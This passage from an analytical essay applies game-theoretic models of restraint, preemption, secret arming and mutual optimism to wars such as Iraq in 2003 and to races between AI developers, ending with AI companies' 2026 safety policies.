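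Let *r* be the probability that one rival assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*r* to her on average, and grabbing power is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. Holding back is therefore at least as good as grabbing only if *r* is 50 per cent or more. If a successful grab is worth 2.5 instead of 2, *r* must be at least about 67 per cent, although she would still be happiest if both held back. If a successful grab is worth more than 3, she will grab power whatever she believes, as A and B do when they would lose little by going to war.

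Suppose she loses *L* by restraining against a grabber, compared with grabbing too, and gains *G* by restraining with a restrainer, compared with taking advantage of him. To restrain, she needs a confidence of at least *L* / (*L* + *G*) that he will restrain too. Both quantities are 1 in the original game. A larger prize for grabbing reduces *G*, and a more damaging surprise increases *L*, so either change raises the confidence she needs.

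Fearon doubts that two governments would fail to solve such a problem, since they could talk. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talking is less useful than it seems. A rival who plans to grab gets 2 if her opponent holds back and only 1 if he grabs too, so she has a reason to promise restraint, just as a rival who plans to hold back does. Her opponent therefore can't infer her plans from her promise.

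### How small doubts spread

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) how a rare type of aggressor can lead everyone else into an arms race. In their model, two players decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows his own inclination to arm but not the other's. Each player would almost certainly be happiest if neither armed, but there is a small chance that he would arm whatever the other did.

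The restraint game can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that rivals differ in what they would gain from successfully seizing power, and that everyone knows how common each type is but not which type their rival is.

| Share of rivals | Payoff from a successful grab | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Above 3 | No confidence is enough |
| 15% | 2.95 | 95% |
| 20% | 2.75 | 80% |
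| 55% | 2.33 | 60% |

If 10 per cent of rivals always grab power, nobody can be more than 90 per cent confident that another rival will hold back. Those who need 95 per cent confidence to hold back themselves will then grab too, raising the share of grabbers to 25 per cent. Confidence falls to 75 per cent, so those who need 80 per cent join in. Now 45 per cent are grabbing and confidence is only 55 per cent, which is too low for the majority, who need 60 per cent. Everyone grabs, although nine in ten would have preferred mutual restraint.

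If only 4 per cent of players were determined to seize power, the others could remain 96 per cent confident that a rival would not, and nobody else would follow. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, however, inclinations vary continuously. Under conditions they identify, there is always some type of player whom slightly more fear would push into arming, so an arms race is certain however rare the committed aggressors are.

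They also found that talk can prevent it. If committed aggressors are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the players first exchange messages that don't directly affect their payoffs, and the probability of an arms race is close to zero. The example suggests why information about types is valuable. If both rivals could rule out that the other belonged to the group that needs 95 per cent, the chance of facing a committed grabber would be only about 12 per cent, and everyone else would hold back. But players can also ignore each other's messages, in which case talking changes nothing.

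Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied a different source of doubt in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010). Their players have slightly different information about their shared situation, so neither can be sure how it looks to the other. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme had shown in 1993 that even tiny doubts of this kind can determine the outcome of simple games. Players show restraint only if it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to show restraint or grab. In the original restraint game, the two choices are equally good for such a player. If a successful grab is worth 2.5, grabbing becomes the better choice, and both players grab.

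Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this approach to separate the wish to exploit a peaceful rival from the fear that the rival will attack first. If both sides know the situation exactly, only the wish to exploit matters, and more weapons help keep the peace because an attacker would suffer more. If each side has private doubts about the situation, fear matters too, and larger arsenals can make peace either more or less likely.

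| Situation | Grab against a restrainer | Both grab | Restrain against a grabber | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large prize for grabbing | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| More weapons, which a surprise attack can destroy | 1.5 | 1 | −3 | 73% |
| Weapons that survive a surprise attack | 0 | −3 | −3.5 | 14% |

In the second row, the additional weapons make seizing power less profitable, but restraint requires more trust because being attacked first has become so dangerous. In the third row, retaliation is devastating no matter who moves first, so moving first gives little protection and even a very suspicious rival can wait. The ability to retaliate reduces fear only if it can survive a first strike, which is why nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines.

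Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that unequal military strength can favour peace when each side is unsure whether the other will attack. According to the insurance argument, evenly matched rivals are the most likely to agree on fair rules, but this finding suggests that they may also be more likely to fight out of fear than a strong state and a weak one.

### Preemptive strikes in the laboratory

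Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, measured the fear of being attacked first in an experiment. They gave each of two participants 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed within 60 seconds, both kept all their money. Almost half of the participants attacked. When only one of the two had a working button, 1 in 26 did. People who attack out of spite should also attack an opponent who can't strike back, so fear of the other's button seems to have been the main motive.

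*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a repeat of the experiment with smaller stakes and 176 students at Hokkaido University. Participants started with 1,000 yen, and an attack cost the victim 500. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This time only 19.3 per cent pressed the button. The researchers had grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was identical whether the partner came from the same group or the other one.

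If both players attack and each is equally likely to be faster, a player who cares only about money should restrain in the 2013 version only if she is at least 82 per cent sure that the other will. Almost half attacked, so attacking was the better choice. In the later version she needed to be only 67 per cent sure, and 81 per cent restrained, so restraint was the better choice. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments, Simunovic says that restraint was clearly better and that players had no reasonable expectation of an attack, which seems wrong for the 2013 version.

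The required confidence does not fully explain why people attack, however. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) started participants with 500 yen and set the victim's loss at 400, which lowers the required confidence to 60 per cent. About 40 per cent attacked in one-to-one games, twice the rate among the Hokkaido students. Each side had five minutes to think before the game began, so panic alone does not explain the attacks.

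The researchers also had groups of three play against individuals and other groups. Groups facing one person attacked most often, at about twice the rate in the other conditions. The researchers had expected people to attack groups more often, because groups seem more threatening. One possible reason for the result is that each member of a defeated group lost 400 yen, so a lone attacker could do three times as much damage as he could suffer. The groups may also have wrongly expected the individual to be frightened and strike first.

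Fear may not be the best predictor of who attacks. Nir Halevy concluded from five studies published in 2017 that preemptive strikes had more to do with a lack of hope, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In one study, participants who recalled a hopeful experience attacked less often than those who recalled a frightening or happy one, or those in the control group. In another, thinking about what makes people trust others also reduced attacks. Fear had no consistent effect across the five studies. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, likewise found that in a group version of the game, a potential threat made people feel intense fear and hope but did not change how they behaved. These findings are compatible with the one-button result, because the belief that an opponent might strike can determine whether people attack even if the emotion of fear does not. But participants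 in all these games risk a few hundred yen or less than a day's wages, and they have no allies, reputation or diplomats.

### Why preemptive wars are rare

Governments have these things, and they seldom behave like the participants with buttons. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars that began mainly because the attacker thought the other side was about to strike. According to Carnegie Council, he found three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. The Six-Day War is the clearest case. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, and Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a single morning. The First World War is the most doubtful, given Fearon's evidence that leaders in 1914 worried about striking first only late in the crisis.

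*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. Its best estimate is that 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. Such wars made up 15 to 18 per cent of major wars between 1815 and 1900, and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. But the study counts the two types together, so it is compatible with Reiter's finding if most of the 23 were preventive, meaning attempts to stop a later shift in power.

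Preemptive wars may be rare partly because governments can seldom be sure an attack is coming. Mobilisation looks much the same whether it is for attack or defence, and a government that mistakes defence for attack and strikes first starts a war it could have avoided. Uncertainty about the other side's plans can therefore be a reason to wait, even though it makes people press the button in laboratory experiments.

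Reiter emphasises the political drawbacks of striking first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would probably attack that day, and the chief of staff wanted to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because Israel would need American help and might not get it if Israel appeared to have started the war. In Fearon's terms, such drawbacks lower the value of war for whoever begins it, and they can outweigh even a considerable military advantage.

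But counting only wars understates the effects of mutual fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players buy weapons they would rather not have, without ever attacking anybody. A government that arms out of fear can call it defence and usually keeps its allies, so the political risks that held Meir back do much less to prevent an arms race.

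## Hidden programmes and disputed odds

Governments that arm out of fear often try to hide it, so a rival may know a great deal about their economy and still not know whether a particular factory makes fertiliser or nerve gas. Uncertainty about rank therefore has several sources, and they lead governments to act in different ways.

| What a government is unsure about | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Who will be stronger in the long run | No reason for equals to attack, but a reason for whichever side is ahead today |
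| What the rival is building now | Attack, if war looks cheap and the weapon would change a great deal |
| What the rival intends | Arming, and sometimes a preemptive attack |
| How well its own plan would work | Caution |

Doubt about its own plan encourages a government to be cautious because it lowers the chance of success the government can count on. Suppose a general's plan has a 90 per cent chance of working if the enemy's radar is as old as it looks, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. A government that thinks both cases equally likely has a 60 per cent chance overall, which is too low to justify breaking an enforced rule in the earlier example of two rivals and one prize. Waiting also gives the government time to find out about the radar before it risks an attack that it cannot take back.

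Ukraine showed such caution before the Russian invasion of February 2022. Russia massed troops near the border during 2021, but Ukraine held an exercise with only 8,500 troops, did not mobilise, and publicly played down American warnings. Many theories of uncertainty and war would have predicted a large Ukrainian mobilisation or even a first strike. Ukraine's leaders did not know what kind of attack to prepare for. In late 2021 they mainly feared a coup or the assassination of President Zelensky, and mobilising might have caused panic that would help a coup succeed. Russia could also have delayed its attack and left Ukraine paying to stay mobilised for months. Zelensky later said that talking openly about the risk would have cost the country $7 billion a month.

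Ukraine's leaders also did not know how much help to expect from the West. The most senior American general predicted that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, and several allies were reluctant to commit themselves. But Ukraine was much weaker than Russia, so striking first would have been a bad idea even if its leaders had known what was coming. The case is better evidence that uncertainty can discourage mobilisation. That restraint weakened Ukraine's defence, because many units were not in their defensive positions when the invasion began.

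### Arming in secret

In the models of expected decline, one side's power usually grows without anybody deciding that it should. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a decision to invest in weapons. A rival may be able to deter that decision, but only if the rival can find out about it.

Their model has two states, a target that may arm and a deterrer that would be worse off if it did. The target first decides in secret whether to pay for a weapons programme. The deterrer then receives intelligence, which reveals an existing programme with some probability but never reports one that does not exist. The deterrer either attacks or proposes a division of whatever the two states are disputing. An attack stops the programme. Otherwise, any programme produces weapons in the following period, and the target can use them to demand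 a larger share.

Let *G* be the amount the weapons would transfer from the deterrer to the target, *k* the price of the programme, and *C* the total loss from a war. If the deterrer can see everything, there is no war, whatever these amounts are. When *G* is larger than *C*, the deterrer would attack any programme it saw, and the target knows this, so it does not pay for one. When *G* is smaller than *C*, the deterrer would rather accept the weapons than fight, so the target can arm openly and get better terms.

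If its rival can't easily see what it is doing, the target is tempted to finish its weapons before the rival finds out. If *d* is the chance of detection, secret arming is worthwhile when (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *k*. Suppose *G* is 0.4, *k* is 0.1 and *C* is 0.2, with one period's benefits worth 1. The target then stays unarmed only if the chance of detection is at least 75 per cent.

Below that level, neither state can afford to be predictable. If the target always armed, the deterrer would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If the target never armed, the deterrer would never attack, and arming would be safe. Debs and Monteiro work out the probabilities at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. For the amounts above, their formulas give these results:

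| Chance of detection | Target arms | Deterrer attacks after finding nothing | Chance of war | Wars against an unarmed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 67% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | Never | Never | None | None |

The target arms less often as its programme becomes easier to hide, yet war becomes more likely, because a deterrer with poor intelligence attacks more often without evidence and more of its attacks hit a target that has no programme. The last two rows show that better intelligence prevents most of the mistaken wars but few of the wars overall at 70 per cent, and prevents all wars at 75 per cent.

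After finding nothing, the deterrer should attack if its remaining suspicion, expressed as a probability, is greater than *C*/*G*, which is 50 per cent in the example. If it would lose only a twentieth as much from war as from the weapons, any suspicion above 5 per cent is enough.

This is also why more effective attacks lead to more mistaken ones. In a longer version of the model, an attack prevents the target from arming for several periods, so the deterrer can spread the loss from war over all of them. If each period counts for 90 per cent of the one before, the loss per period is about 15 per cent of the total when an attack prevents arming for ten periods, and 53 per cent when it does so for only one. The deterrer is then willing to act on a weaker suspicion, which is more often wrong. Similarly, halving *C* in the example, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, doubles the share of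 wars against an unarmed target from 25 to 50 per cent.

Debs and Monteiro find that the deterrer can sometimes keep the target from arming by paying it, but the payments create a reason for war, since a successful attack would disarm the target without payment. The arrangement can fail even if both states care a great deal about the future.

The model probably exaggerates how much risk a target would take. The deterrer's offers leave the target no better off than a war would, so a target that is caught and attacked loses only what it spent on the programme. Real leaders may also lose office or their lives. If an attack took another 0.2 from the target in the example, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But intelligence services sometimes report weapons programmes that do not exist, and the model leaves out the wars that such false alarms could cause.

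### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use their model to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The invaders said they were acting to stop Saddam Hussein from developing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq turned out to have no such weapons and no consistent programme to make them.

Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, an online debate with the political scientist David Lake, that rational leaders could have made this mistake. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been nearly immune to American attack, which made *G* large. The easy victory in the Gulf War of 1991 suggested that *C* would be small. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 made officials less confident that they would detect a threat in time, and more worried about the consequences of missing one. United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 after almost four years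 away, but their findings were ambiguous.

Under the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, the government should treat unlikely but catastrophic threats as if they were certain. This is an extreme version of the rule about remaining suspicion. In the model, a 1 per cent suspicion justifies war only if the weapons would do at least a hundred times as much damage as the war.

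North Korea did have a nuclear programme, yet the United States did not invade it. Debs and Monteiro explain that North Korea could have inflicted terrible losses on America's allies with conventional weapons. This already limited what the United States could do, so nuclear weapons would have changed less than in Iraq. The comparison is helpful, but nobody measured *C* or *G* before the decisions. Debs and Monteiro also argued in 2013 that attacking Iran would be too costly and would probably not end its nuclear programme. Israel attacked anyway in June 2025, which also fits the model if Israel thought the cost was lower or the danger greater. The theory is difficult to test because it can fit either decision in this way.

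Lake had already criticised rational explanations of the war in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), which argues that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves. In the 2013 debate, he asked where the uncertainty was, since nearly everybody in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Saddam did not try to clear up the doubt. Lake thinks he wanted Iran and his own potentially rebellious Shia population to believe that he might have such weapons. Lake also objected that the administration had considered the cost of removing Saddam but not of governing Iraq afterwards.

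Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out and doubted they would notice a future attempt in time. Saddam had also been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so this could not explain why the war came in 2003. Debs and Monteiro accept that misperceptions affected events, but deny that misperceptions caused the war, because it could have happened without them.

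Their reply about uncertainty is reasonable, because the model requires only that officials could not rule out a programme. Their claim about causes is weaker, because a factor can cause an event that could have happened without it, as when a dropped cigarette starts a fire that could have started another way. Lake's point about cost also holds, because the model takes the government's estimates as given. If the administration expected war to cost 5 per cent as much as a nuclear-armed Iraq, and the true figure was 25 per cent, it should have required five times as much suspicion before invading.

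### When both sides expect to win

Two rivals may see each other's weapons and still disagree about who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin because the two sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 1 in total, and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning them all but would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each will then insist on at least 0.6, so no division can satisfy both. This mutual optimism gives both sides a reason to seize power even if their real chances are equal.

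Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that a rational government should become less sure of its own strength when a well-informed opponent is willing to fight, because the opponent probably has good reason for its confidence. They prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states when war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) defend Blainey's explanation. They argue that Fey and Ramsay's proof lets one side impose peace on terms that the other finds worse than war. In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, one state makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak, and the opponent either accepts or fights. A generous offer ensures peace but concedes more than a weak opponent would require, while a low offer concedes less but leads to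 war if the opponent is strong.

For example, suppose a strong opponent would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. The state can offer 0.65, which any opponent will accept, or 0.35, which only a weak one will. According to Slantchev and Tarar's formula, it should make the low offer unless it is more than 75 per cent sure that its opponent is strong.

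If the state is 70 per cent sure that its enemy is strong, it can get 0.35 for certain by making the generous offer, or an average of 0.37 by making the low one. It therefore accepts a 70 per cent risk of war for an average gain of 0.02. Slantchev and Tarar would call this state optimistic, which seems a strange word, because the state thinks its enemy is probably strong and expects only 0.34 from a war, less than it would get from the generous offer. It makes the low offer because the enemy might accept it. This supports the later argument in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) that in such models war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

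A real government could raise its offer after a refusal, but if it always did, weak opponents would refuse too. A strong opponent cannot prove its strength by claiming it. It could show its secret weapons, but that might help the other side defend against them. Debs (2020) concludes in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that mutual optimism remains a rational explanation for war because countries find it hard to infer their enemies' motives. An opponent that refuses to back down may be confident of winning, or may believe that war is coming whatever it does. Rivals can therefore learn something from each other's confidence, but often not enough to agree on the odds.

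### How much AI rivals can see of each other

The physical side of AI development is hard to hide. A large data centre takes up a lot of land and needs power lines, cooling equipment and often its own generators, all of which are visible from the air. In 2025, environmental campaigners used thermal images to count more than thirty gas turbines running at a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had applied for permits for fifteen. Observers can use such findings to roughly estimate computing power. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site that draws 140 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips.

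Such estimates are less reliable when a company spreads its chips over several sites or rents them abroad. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips and that the final training used about $5.6 million worth of computing, not counting earlier research and experiments. Some outsiders believed the company had access to about 50,000 advanced chips, and people drew very different conclusions about how efficient its methods were depending on which numbers they accepted.

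Training methods are much harder to observe than data centres. A technique that halves the computing needed to train a model is as useful as a second data centre, but a handful of researchers can develop it and store it in a few files. Some of this knowledge gets out through published papers, staff who change jobs, and espionage. Rivals can also test released models, but unreleased ones are harder to assess. Outsiders learned of one such model's abilities only because OpenAI announced in July 2025 that the experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company said it would not release a model with this ability for several months.

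In Debs and Monteiro's model, deterrence works if the deterrer can tell a state that is arming from one that is not. A rival can't tell this by counting data centres, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, design drugs or train a system meant to give its owner a decisive advantage. Every leading company is building data centres, so a rival learns very little from seeing one more. Debs and Monteiro also assume a delay between the decision to arm and the arrival of the weapons, during which the deterrer can act. Building a data centre takes long enough to allow such a delay, but a company can run a better algorithm on its existing chips as soon as its researchers get it working.

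Secrecy about unreleased models could also produce mutual optimism. Suppose two companies are equally advanced, and each keeps its best model private for six months. If each compares its own private model with the other's public one, both will believe they are six months ahead. They could correct for this by assuming that the rival also has a better unreleased model, as Fey and Ramsay would expect of rational actors, but neither knows whether that model is two months or twelve ahead of the rival's public one.

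## Racing when the winner takes most

A company that suspects its rival of hiding a better model can respond by shortening its safety tests, moving researchers from safety to development, or releasing a system sooner than it would like. Racing of this kind is seizure without violence, because each competitor gives up safety or time to improve its chance of finishing first. In most of the earlier examples, whoever seized the prize was safe, but a careless winner of a race to build a dangerous technology can cause a disaster that harms everybody, including itself. It seems natural to expect this shared danger to hold the competitors back.

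### How much safety competitors give up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

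In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness, because a team that abandons safety completely raises its score by only 1. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

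| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Skill makes the race safer. Enmity makes it more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. With five teams, the three figures in the second row rise to 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

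Knowing which team is ahead, and by how much, can make a race dangerous. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.3 and that enmity is 1. The second team gains nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would give up all its safety to win. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would rather let a fairly careful rival win than win recklessly itself. If the teams know they are exactly equal, both give up safety altogether.

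A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has much less to gain by cutting corners. It may be so far ahead or behind that cutting corners makes no difference to who wins, but whenever it wins, it bears the added risk. This resembles the veil of uncertainty, since teams that do not know their rank behave more carefully, even without an agreement. However, they are careful because recklessness is unlikely to change the result, not because they are insuring themselves against a low rank. Even complete ignorance leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster if the maximum capability falls to 0.5 in the first row.

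### When better information makes a race safer

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the choice between safety and performance but lets the weaker of two states win sometimes. A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is the race's "decisiveness" and the lead is the state's score minus its rival's. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 65 per cent chance if *m* is 6 and a 99 per cent chance if *m* is 50.

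Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting safety a little then raises the chance of winning a lot. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities or only their own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In a very decisive race, the added danger between close rivals can outweigh the reduced danger between distant ones, as Armstrong and colleagues found for bitter enemies. When luck matters more, close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, the switch happens at a decisiveness of about 6. Not knowing one's own capability is never more dangerous than knowing it, although few real competitors know so little.

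They illustrate these results with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. American officials could not check the boast, believed they were behind and hurried to catch up. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was far ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a known large gap calms a race. Missile counts are in any case a poor measure of how much safety a country gives up.

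The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, fits better. In October 1957 the Soviet Union showed openly that it had a small lead, and President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the American satellite programme priority. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The safety of openness in AI development depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress. Much recent AI development has been like this, with companies training larger models on more chips. If AGI instead requires a new idea, luck will matter more and openness should be safer.

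The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing an unsafe system before the race is over. Each state then bears the consequences of the other's carelessness, so its own caution protects it less and it has less reason to be careful.

### When restraint is stable

These models take the race as given and describe how carefully the competitors run it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, ask when two countries would choose not to race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will build AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes the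 same expected loss from catastrophe, *c*, on both.

A country that accelerates against a slower rival gains *g* in expected benefits, before counting the catastrophe:

*g* = (0.5 − *x*) × (value of finishing first − value of finishing second)

If *g* is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger than *g*, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating.

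Suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2 and *x* is 0.2, so that *g* is 2.4. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Choices | If catastrophe costs 1.5 | If catastrophe costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Both accelerate | 4.5 | 3 |

The countries in the right-hand column are in the same position as the hesitant rivals in the earlier restraint game. Each would hold back if it were sure enough that the other would too. The confidence they need is *g* / *c*, which is 80 per cent here. If the catastrophe were worse, with *c* at 24, they would need only 10 per cent. Shared danger therefore favours restraint in this model, provided each country thinks the other might hold back.

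Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI products. If they choose a pace once and keep to it, these returns can make restraint stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. With a catastrophe cost of 1.5 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, a country must earn at least 0.1 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 0.9 more. Such a bonus seems unlikely, because companies that release better models sooner usually earn more, unless customers or regulators punish them for carelessness.

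Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other did in the last round. Suppose both hold back until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If we ignore interim returns, the country that accelerates first keeps its advantage for only one round. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, that advantage is worth a tenth of *g*, or 0.24, much less than the 1.5 the country loses by making a catastrophe more likely. Both countries therefore hold back, although they would race if they could choose only once.

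The threat works only if cheating is detected. In this example, a country that could hide its cheating for nine rounds would still do better to keep the agreement, but one that could hide it for ten would break it. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification. The agreement also weakens as AGI approaches. If the chance of AGI rises to 70 per cent per round, a single round of cheating is worth 1.68, and both countries accelerate even if each can detect cheating immediately. The model keeps this chance constant, so it probably overstates how durable restraint would be when AGI is close.

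### Whether a shared catastrophe can stop a race

Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He considers two rivals who are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment and, if the system is safe, takes nearly the whole prize. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 4, deployment costs 1, a catastrophe would cost each rival 20, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe. The rival that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −1.8. The other gets no prize but faces the same danger, so it can expect −4. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so.

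Doubling the catastrophe lowers the two payoffs to −5.8 and −8. Going first is still better by 2.2 because the catastrophe affects both payoffs equally, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. A prize of only 1.25 is enough to make going first better than going second, however large the catastrophe. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only with a prize of 6.25, or 11.25 when the catastrophe doubles. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe grows.

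The algebra is correct, but it compares only going first with going second. A rival that waits may also find that the other waits too, in which case nobody deploys and both get 0. Let each believe with some probability that the other will wait. If deploying now guarantees first place, the confidence a rival needs in order to wait is as follows:

| Cost of catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Confidence needed to wait |
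|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.8 | −4 | 55% |
| 40 | −5.8 | −8 | 28% |
| 200 | −37.8 | −40 | 6% |

A larger catastrophe now makes waiting much more attractive, just as it makes restraint more attractive in the RAND model. The two models appear to contradict each other because, as Tan explains, he takes the rival's acceleration for granted, while Abraham and colleagues describe rivals who can still choose whether to start. A large enough catastrophe justifies waiting if there is even a small chance that the rival will not deploy, but no catastrophe does if the rival is certain to.

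He contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a larger catastrophe does deter attack. In the standoff, a government that does not attack expects to survive because it expects its rival not to attack either. Shared harm cannot explain the difference, since nuclear war would also devastate both sides. If anything stops the race, it is a belief that the rival will also hold back, and fear of catastrophe helps only by making that belief more valuable.

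The cancellation effect also depends on the danger being the same whoever deploys. Suppose one rival withdraws and the other, no longer under pressure, tests its system until it is 95 per cent safe. The rival that withdraws can then expect −1, which is better than the −1.8 it would get by deploying first. The remaining rival is in the position of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* whose comfortable margin lets it be careful. But if a company thinks its own system would be 80 per cent safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, a catastrophe of 20 adds 2 to the value of going first, and a catastrophe of 40 adds 4. Tan calls this added value the saviour premium, and it may put the people most worried about disaster in the greatest hurry to deploy.

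Tan concludes that a limited disaster that frightens both rivals will not slow the race unless it leads to new rules. He also concludes that verification helps while it shows that the rival is far from deploying, but a competitor that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing. In the example, the second-placed rival would have to receive about 44 per cent of the prize before either had a reason to wait as long as would be best for the two together. Alternatively, a regulator could make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. The ideal deposit is twice what each side would lose in the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay.

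### What the AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, revised its policy on dangerous capabilities. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin criticised the company for this change, as well as for $500 billion in deals for computing power and a draft bill that would override parts of state law.

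The change closely follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader is careful in proportion to its lead. It also makes the company least likely to pause when the race is closest and most dangerous. If every company adopted the same policy, at most one would ever have to pause, because two competitors cannot both have a significant lead over each other, and each would have a defensible reason to try to get ahead.

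AI company employees took a different approach in July, when they signed a letter asking for a coordinated ability to slow down. Under such an arrangement, nobody has to be ahead as long as everyone believes the others will slow down too. The letter is evidence that some people in the industry would prefer mutual restraint to racing, but it is weaker evidence of what the executives and investors who decide the pace would prefer.

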